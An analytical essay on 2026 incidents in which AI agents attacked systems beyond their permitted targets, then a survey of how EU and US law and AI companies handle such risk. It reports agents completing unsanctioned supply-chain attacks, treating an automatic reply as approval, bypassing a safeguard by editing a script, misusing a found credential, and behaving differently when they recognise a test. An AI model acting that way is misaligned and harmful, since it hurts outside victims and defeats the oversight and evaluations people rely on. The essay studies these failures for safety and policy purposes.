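Tests can at least compare models under the same conditions, but how the models rank depends on the test. In September AISI published a simulation of *supply-chain attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The simulated targets were outside the scope of the agents' task. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers, but this time the agents could not reach live systems, so they did no damage. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

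OpenAI got the opposite ranking from a test based on the Hugging Face attack. The test, run without OpenAI's production safeguards, measured whether agents with difficult or impossible tasks attacked anything beyond their permitted targets. OpenAI also simulated ordinary coding work inside the company and counted serious warnings about the agents' behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the numbers for that simulation.

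| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI: went beyond the permitted targets | 48% of cases | 0% of cases |
| OpenAI: serious warnings during simulated coding work | 73 | 34 in 54,218 tasks |

The coding simulation is the closest of the three to ordinary use. Astra's 34 warnings amount to about one in 1,600 tasks. In one case it used a credential it had found to read private messages, and in another it changed a script to get around a safeguard. These cases are less serious than an attack on a stranger, but a company that gave its agents 16,000 similar tasks a day could expect about ten of them daily.

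The rankings may conflict because Astra had improved at avoiding the kind of failure seen in July but not other kinds. Car makers can similarly strengthen the part of a car that a crash test hits. AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, says that assessing a model fully also requires finding failures that earlier models never had, which AISI calls an unsolved problem.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. A human supervisor might have said no. But Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

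### When a model recognises a test

Astra's reasoning sometimes included notes that the reply was probably automatic. AISI calls this kind of awareness the main limitation of its simulation, because a model may behave differently once it detects signs that its surroundings aren't real.

A model that recognises a test may behave better in order to pass, much as Volkswagen's cars were programmed to emit less during emissions tests. It may also behave worse because it treats its actions as harmless. Suppose Astra recognised the simulation in half of its runs. Its overall rate of 29.2% would then be consistent with any rate from 0% to 58% in the other half, where it took the targets to be real. If it recognised the simulation in only a tenth of its runs, the range would narrow to between 21% and 32%.

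A result of 0% is stronger evidence, since it means that the model behaved well in every run, including any it did not recognise as tests. It is weak evidence only if the model recognised nearly all the runs as tests. In September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, partly because of its findings on how models recognise tests.

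Testers can check a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works, for signs that it has recognized a test. The card has a section on cases where the model reasons there about how it will be graded. But a model might notice a test without writing that it has, and OpenAI sees a need for methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Models also make the opposite mistake of taking the real world for a test. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned correctly that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be wrong. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. When automated scanners began installing the package, it thought they were part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but continued.

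Training a model to behave well whenever it classifies its actions as real would not be enough, because it could mistake a real situation for a simulation and cause harm.

### The case for an ordinary engineering fault

Together, these incidents did less damage than many ordinary cyberattacks and caused no known deaths. Much of what went wrong also has a mundane explanation. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, since it had told the models they were offline and instructed them to attack. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets when they had open internet access and no classifiers. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the July attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

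On this reading, the remedies are familiar. Testers should check that a supposedly closed network is closed, tell agents what is off limits and watch the tests as they run. AISI isolated its machines within an hour of the alert, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts. The package registry's ordinary security systems also limited the damage by removing the malware. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the July attack as unsafe, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own. Both claims are plausible, but each company is assessing products it sells.

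The explanation fits Anthropic's incidents best. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew their actions were out of scope and unethical. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security. AISI's mistaken instructions don't fully explain its agents' behavior either, since some behaved the same way when they had all the information needed to solve the task as intended.

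These incidents were also found later, and contained less securely, than "found and contained" suggests. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack emerged more than two months before it, and OpenAI missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled. Anthropic took three months to discover its earliest incident, which happened in April, and the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. AISI was much quicker, but its agents had still been active for three days. The institute admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding, and only narrowly.

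The limited damage so far may not last either, because models are getting better at hacking. In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no human defenders and was unlike most real ones. The agents were doing what AISI had asked, so the break-ins were not accidents, but an agent with that ability could do more damage in an accident than the ones that guessed weak passwords in Anthropic's tests.

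Zero Energy also gives some support to the engineering view, because it shows that a second barrier can contain a mistake that engineers failed to prevent. A configuration error again gave the agents more access than AISI had intended, even though the institute had tightened its procedures since July. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI had kept internet access off this time, so the error distorted the test but gave the agents no way to reach outsiders.

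Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the July attack, is much more worried. Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". The first claim is easier to support than the second. Smaller incidents have come to light since July, giving people more chances to learn, but nobody knows whether a very large accident would come with any warning.

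### Data that would decide between the readings

If the incidents were mainly due to configuration faults, unsanctioned attacks should almost disappear once testers close the network and state the limits clearly, even on tasks unlike those that went wrong before. If the models have a general tendency to do whatever completes the task, some attacks will continue and become more serious as the models improve. Astra's attacks after AISI rewrote its instructions are some evidence against the first explanation, though they happened in a simulation that the model may have recognised.

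A better experiment would give the same tasks to many agents and vary one condition at a time: whether the task is possible, whether the instructions state the limits, and whether the safeguards are on. This would show how much each condition contributes. We cannot work that out from the incidents because several things went wrong at once in each.

For an accident rate, companies would have to publish figures on ordinary use:

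- The number of tasks or hours, by type of task and with the normal safeguards on.
- Every unsanctioned action that a fixed search method finds, including harmless ones.
- How many separate causes those actions had.
- How long each one went unnoticed, and how much damage it did.

Many companies that use agents could not supply a count of tasks. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes security experts who think agents may be misbehaving inside firms that don't monitor them. Cross cites a survey by the company Salt Security in which nearly half of security and technology professionals knew or suspected that an agent had taken unauthorised action in the past year. The survey combines known and suspected cases and counts a firm with one agent the same as a firm with thousands, so it can't replace a count of tasks.

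A record without serious incidents is weaker evidence of safety when the tasks are not independent. If agents completed 30,000 independent tasks without a serious incident, we could be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. But if those tasks ran in 30 batches, and the agents in each batch could influence one another as they did in July, the record would be closer to 30 observations than to 30,000. It would then show, with the same confidence, only that serious incidents occur in fewer than about one batch in ten.

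Counts also don't show why agents behave as they do. METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's fixes would remove the cause, according to The Decoder. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could test this by training otherwise similar agents without the collaboration training and seeing whether they still join in.

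## How laws and companies decide

Nobody has the figures on ordinary use that would show how dangerous AI agents are, but governments and companies still have to decide what to allow. The European Union (EU) and the United States each use both precaution and risk-benefit comparison, though people often associate the EU with the first and the United States with the second. The approach to medicines and the approach to cars may differ more within one country than the approach to either differs between the EU and the United States.

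### Precaution in EU law

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains when EU officials may rely on the principle. Someone must first have identified a possible harm, and scientists must have evaluated it as fully as they can. If the evaluation leaves the risk too uncertain, officials may act. Any measure they take should:

- be proportional to the level of protection they have chosen
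- treat comparable situations alike
- be consistent with earlier measures in similar areas
- take account of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting
- be open to review as the science develops
- be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The fourth requirement makes a risk-benefit comparison part of the precautionary principle, though health counts for more than money in that comparison. The Commission also rejects zero risk as a goal. It accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but in other cases officials may fund research, inform the public or do nothing.

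A precautionary measure lasts as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high, which could be forever if nobody does the research. Requiring producers to supply the evidence helps, because a producer who wants to sell a product has a good reason to pay for the studies. For medicines, pesticides and food additives, EU law always puts the burden of proof on the producer. For most other products, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers and their associations must show the danger, unless officials shift the burden in a particular case.

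### The Pfizer case

A dispute about animal feed shows how much evidence an EU court requires to justify precaution. Farmers used to give animals small doses of antibiotics to make them grow faster. In 1998 the EU's member governments withdrew permission for four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk in Denmark, which had already banned it. Denmark then submitted a new study on rats, but the committee thought the study added nothing.

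Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court. In 1999 a judge refused to suspend the ban during the case, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). Pfizer lost the case in 2002.

Segnana (2002) sets out the court's reasoning in *The Precautionary Principle*. The authorities don't need conclusive evidence that a risk is real, since waiting for the harm to appear would defeat the purpose of precaution. But they can't act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. They must obtain a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow. They may reject their advisers' conclusion if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. How much risk to accept is then a political decision, because scientists have no democratic mandate to make it.

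Segnana thinks the court was right to separate scientific advice from political responsibility. The separation makes sense, but it leaves the authorities a lot of freedom, because the court overturns their conclusions only for a manifest error. In a parallel case about another of the four antibiotics, the court upheld the ban even though the Commission had not consulted the committee about that drug.

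Harm from AI agents that break into computers would probably pass the court's test, since investigators have documented several such break-ins. The risk of human extinction would have more difficulty passing. Researchers have studied how AI might cause it, but a judge would have to decide whether arguments about future systems are a scientific assessment or conjecture.

### Prohibitions in the AI Act

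The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026), the Act prohibits systems with unacceptable risk, sets requirements for high-risk systems and leaves minimal-risk systems alone.

Even the Act's prohibitions involve some weighing. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, for example, except for medical or safety purposes. A program that detects when a pilot is falling asleep might qualify, while one that checks whether a cashier is cheerful would not. Gasiola and colleagues point out that both programs may interfere just as much with workers' rights, so the purpose must make the difference.

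Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, regards the Act's prohibitions as an application of the precautionary principle. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, also see traces of precaution in them, but argue that EU digital law has mostly shifted its focus from scientific uncertainty to protecting fundamental rights. The second account seems closer to the truth. For example, the Act bans *social scoring*, in which authorities or companies rate people's behaviour and then treat some of them unfairly because of it, and people can object to this without better data on its effects.

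The rules apply in stages. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems and added new prohibitions, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
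| Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

### Acceptable residual risk

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk, called *residual risk*, is acceptable. The Act sets no numerical threshold for what is acceptable.

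Teichmann fills the gap with the standard that Britain's Health and Safety Executive applies to tolerable risks, which lets a provider stop adding safety measures when the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. This standard is sensible, but the Act is stricter in one place, where it requires providers to design risks out "as far as technically feasible".

Suppose a hospital program that ranks emergency patients misses 30 dangerous cases a year. One change to the software would cost €50,000 and prevent ten of these errors. Another would cost €200 million and prevent one more. Under the British standard, the provider has to make the first change but not the second. Under a literal reading of the Act, it has to make both, since both are technically feasible. A court could avoid requiring the second change by applying *proportionality*, the principle in EU law that a measure must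 not impose an excessive burden.

The provider also makes the first judgement about its own system's risk. Gasiola and colleagues note that the EU has published no official method for calculating risk and warn of "risk hacking", where a company chooses its method to get a lower classification. For example, a recruitment program might wrongly reject 1 applicant in 1,000 because of their ethnic origin. The company could report the risk to each applicant, which is 0.1%. But if 200,000 people apply each year, the program will discriminate against about 200 of them, so it is virtually certain to harm somebody.

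They recommend starting with the severity of the harm, which leaves less room for this kind of choice. They don't think regulators should let companies choose the method.

### Systemic risk and loss of control

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Developers of these models can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to show that they comply. Most leading developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused to sign.

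Signatories must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For each risk, the company works out what could happen, estimates how likely and severe it is, and compares the result with acceptance criteria it wrote in advance. It may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict the model or keep it off the market.

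Under this rule, a company cannot decide that a model's profits outweigh an unacceptable risk. But the company writes the criteria for unacceptable risk, and it doesn't need the European AI Office's approval before releasing a model. The Code of Practice also cites both proportionality and precaution. Under the Code, scrutiny should be in proportion to the risk, and where data are lacking, companies should take account of how their models seem to be developing.

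The rules also leave a gap before a model is released. The Act generally exempts research and testing on models that have not yet reached the market. The Code of Practice covers development, but mainly for models that a company plans to sell. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so these duties may not have applied to that model.

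In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider how much testing a regulator may demand. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office, but they write in a personal capacity. Under EU law, a test must be *suitable* (it provides useful information about the risk), *necessary* (no less burdensome test would work as well) and *balanced* (its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit). They suggest starting with less burdensome tests and moving to more realistic ones only if the model does well or the results are unclear.

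For example, suppose an easy hacking test costs €10,000, a realistic one costs €1 million, and 16 out of 20 models clearly fail the easy one. Giving all 20 models the realistic test would cost €20 million. Giving them all the easy test first, then giving the realistic test only to the other four, would cost €4.2 million. Mougan and colleagues reconcile this approach with precaution by continuing to test until the testers are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

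Using a cheap test to decide which models need an expensive one works only if the models perform as well as they can. If a model can recognise the cheap test and deliberately fail it, the test may clear the models that most need the expensive one.

### Medicines before sale, cars after defects

American law puts the burden of proof on drug makers, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges their evidence by comparing a drug's risks with its benefits. In 1937 a liquid medicine that nobody had tested for safety killed more than 100 people, and Congress then required makers to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after thalidomide, it also required them to show that the drugs worked. The FDA might approve a cancer drug that damages the heart of 1 patient in 100, but it would reject a headache pill that did the same.

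Since 1992, the FDA has also approved some drugs for serious conditions on early signs of benefit, provided the maker completes further trials. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. A larger trial published in 2019 found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. So a conditional approval can be slow to undo, even when the regulator has the power to withdraw it.

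Cars are regulated in almost the opposite way. American carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the government can test cars afterwards and order a recall if it finds a defect. This lets new models reach buyers quickly, but drivers may be the first to discover a fault. Airbags made by the Japanese company Takata could explode and spray metal at drivers and passengers. The first recall, in 2008, covered about 4,000 cars, but recalls eventually covered about 67 million airbags in the United States, where the defect killed more than 25 people.

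Takata supplied airbags to many carmakers, so one fault affected much of the industry. But the airbags failed one at a time over many years, which gave investigators a chance to find the cause. Recalls protect poorly against a fault that could cause failures everywhere on the same day.

### American cost-benefit analysis

Since 1981, American presidents have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major new rules. Under a 1993 order, an agency should adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs, unless a statute says otherwise. If a life is worth $10 million, a rule that costs $500 million a year and has no other benefits needs to save at least 50 lives a year.

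Comparing risks and benefits seems to require a probability for every harm, which agencies often don't have. One solution is *break-even analysis*, which the Department of Homeland Security has used for rules against terrorism. The agency calculates how much a rule would have to reduce the chance of an attack to be worthwhile, without estimating the chance itself. For example, a rule that costs $1 billion a year and guards against an attack that would cost $500 billion breaks even if it cuts the yearly chance of that attack by 0.2 percentage points. Officials can then ask whether a reduction of that size is plausible. The same method would work for a rule on AI agents, but someone would first have to put a value on the disaster the rule is meant to prevent.

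Some American laws are also far more precautionary than the EU's guidelines. The Delaney Clause of 1958 forbids the FDA to approve any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw permission for the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that does not occur in people. The FDA did not claim that the dye endangered anyone. The ban did little harm, because other dyes can make sweets red, but the same clause could ban an additive that saved lives.

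### State laws on frontier AI

American states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from AI, but the best-known ones rely on disclosure more than prohibition. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

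- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only single incidents, so a thousand separate attacks that each did $10 million of damage would fall outside it, even though they would cost $10 billion in total.

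Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not bar them from releasing a dangerous model, but a company that breaks its own published plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives some legal force to promises that were previously voluntary, though it may also encourage companies to promise less. The penalty is small for these companies, since the law counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

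New York came closer to a rule against release in 2025, when its legislature passed the RAISE Act. The bill would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law, including its definition of catastrophic risk, close to California's. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

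States have been more willing to ban particular uses. In 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy, though licensed therapists may use AI for tasks such as paperwork. It is easier to say what is wrong with one use than to decide whether a model with thousands of uses is too dangerous to release.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case.

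A developer could write a safety case for an AI agent that does security research. The main claim might be that the agent will not damage any system outside the company. Three claims could support it: the agent's network has no route to the internet, a monitor would detect an attempt to escape, and staff could stop the agent in time. The developer has to provide evidence for each claim. A safety case would have been useful before Anthropic's agents broke into real companies, because somebody would have had to check whether the test network was really closed.

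A safety case shifts the burden of proof if the developer has to wait for someone else to accept it. An oil platform operator, for example, can't start until the regulator accepts its safety case, whereas in California the state has to show that a company broke the law. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Such rules would shift the burden only if they barred a developer from proceeding until the regulator was persuaded.

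The standard of proof matters just as much. A regulator that demanded proof of no possible harm would in effect be applying the super-strong precautionary principle, while one that accepted any well-written document would achieve very little. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case, which missed the fault, had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Someone whose job depends on a system going ahead is not the best person to look for reasons to stop it.

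### What companies promise about pausing

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. It dropped this promise in February 2026 in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

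There is a serious argument for such exceptions. Suppose a careful company's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and its careless rival's has a 5% chance. If only the leading model matters, and the careful company pauses while its rival doesn't, the risk rises from 2% to 5%. But the argument assumes the pause has no effect on the rival, and every company can regard itself as the careful one. If they all reason this way, none of them pauses, even if they would all prefer that everyone did.

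Companies can escape this trap if each promises to pause if the others do, and each can check that the others have kept their word. A promise to continue if others continue gives a rival much less reason to stop.

Companies did pause some of their work in 2026, after their agents had caused harm or escaped their limits:

| Company | What it paused or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
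| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident of additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced at the time |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press reported the third pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), and Reuters reported the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). By December the UK's AI Security Institute was testing a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the September pause evidently did not delay OpenAI for long.

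These pauses show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without losing its position, but not that it would stop for a year. The companies also chose the conditions for restarting, and no outsider had the power to prolong the pauses.

### Pacing the frontier

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed three steps to slow AI development (summarised by ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them, then coordinate with each other on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to match it.

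The order makes sense, because companies can't agree on a pace unless they can see how fast the others are going. Evaluators inside a company could also notice problems that the company has missed or would rather not report. But an evaluator who can only observe is much weaker than one who can delay a release. Even with a system of outside safety assessments, the AI Futures Project guesses that the chance of losing control would be about 40%.

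The second step is harder. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies might need a government's permission to slow down together. Meta was also less enthusiastic. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

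On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

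The accord therefore resembles Amodei's first step more than his second. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Auditors could still make a difference if they publish their findings, because investors, insurers and legislators could act on them. If only the company sees the audit, little will change when the company disagrees with the result.

### Would rivals gain?

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. The strength of this objection depends on the size of the lead and the length of the pause. If its rival kept going at the same speed, a country six months ahead would lose half its lead by pausing for three months and would fall behind by pausing for a year. The rival might also slow down, because it learns partly by copying the leader.

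China also restricts AI. In July 2026 it introduced rules for AI services that imitate human companions, and ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some of their products, as the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These talks are far from an agreement to limit the pace of AI development, but they weaken the claim that cooperation is impossible.

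The objection also applies to some restrictions much more than others. Requiring testers to check whether a network is closed, for example, causes a delay of a few days, which is too short to let a rival win the race.

### Would the largest companies benefit?

Rules can protect large companies from small ones, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for both. A $5 million safety assessment would take 5% of annual revenue at a company that earns $100 million a year, but only 0.01% at one that earns $50 billion. A general pause could also keep today's leading companies ahead.

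Legislators have tried to address this by exempting smaller companies from some duties. California reserves its main duties for large developers, and the Code of Practice allows small and medium-sized firms to comply in simpler ways. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. Thresholds based on a model's capabilities would match the danger more closely, and governments could pay part of the cost of testing for companies that can't afford it.

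If Anthropic might profit from a rule, that isn't evidence that the rule is wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone else write it.

### Did earlier warnings fail?

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote passable paragraphs, because the company feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics of AI restrictions often cite this episode as a false alarm.

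Few people lost much by waiting nine months for the full version of GPT-2, and OpenAI released smaller versions in the meantime to see what people did with them. GPT-2 could only write paragraphs, so we can learn little from it about the danger from a model that can break into computers.

But repeated false alarms are evidence about how reliable the people who raise them are. If a developer warns about 90% of its dangerous models and 30% of its safe ones, a warning triples the odds that a model is dangerous. If it warns about nearly every model, its warnings carry almost no information. If developers stated in advance what they expect to happen and by when, others could check how often they were right.
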